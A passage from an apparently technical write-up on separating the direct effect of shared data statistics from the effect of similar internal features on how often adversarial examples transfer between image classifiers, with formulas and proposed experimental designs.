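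The effects in the lower part depend on how often each combination arises in ordinary training. Suppose 90% of pairs that use the same statistic have similar internals, but only 20% of pairs that use different ones. Write $T(s, m)$ for the transfer rate, where $s$ is 1 for the same statistic and 0 for different ones, and $m$ is 1 for similar internals and 0 for dissimilar ones. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.2$, the direct effect is

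$$p_0\big[T(1,1) - T(0,1)\big] + (1 - p_0)\big[T(1,0) - T(0,0)\big]$$

and the effect through internals is

$$(p_1 - p_0)\big[T(1,1) - T(1,0)\big]$$

In the last column, these come to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 30 points and 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 points.

An experiment that changes only the data measures the total effect, which is between 40 and 55 points in every column. It would show that shared statistics greatly increase transfer even if they acted almost entirely by making the models' internals similar. Telling the columns apart requires testing the combinations of data and internals that ordinary training seldom produces.

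Separating the two effects can be misleading when transfer requires both similar internals and similar statistics. In the third column, similar internals appear to account for most of the effect, but adversarial examples transfer only 9% of the time between networks with similar internals and different statistics. Researchers should therefore report all four transfer rates.

Researchers would have to construct networks deliberately to fill the table. To get the same statistic with dissimilar internals, they could combine a single planted cue with a decorrelation penalty. Re-encoding a trained network, as in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, would not work instead, because every input attack transfers to the copy. To get different statistics with similar internals, they could train two final classifiers on one frozen network that represents both colour and shape, one with colour labels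 and the other with shape labels. They could also train separate networks on different cues and reverse the sign of the decorrelation penalty so that it rewards similar features.

Sorting ordinary networks into the four combinations after training would be easier, but a difference in transfer rates caused by architecture could then be mistaken for an effect of internal features.
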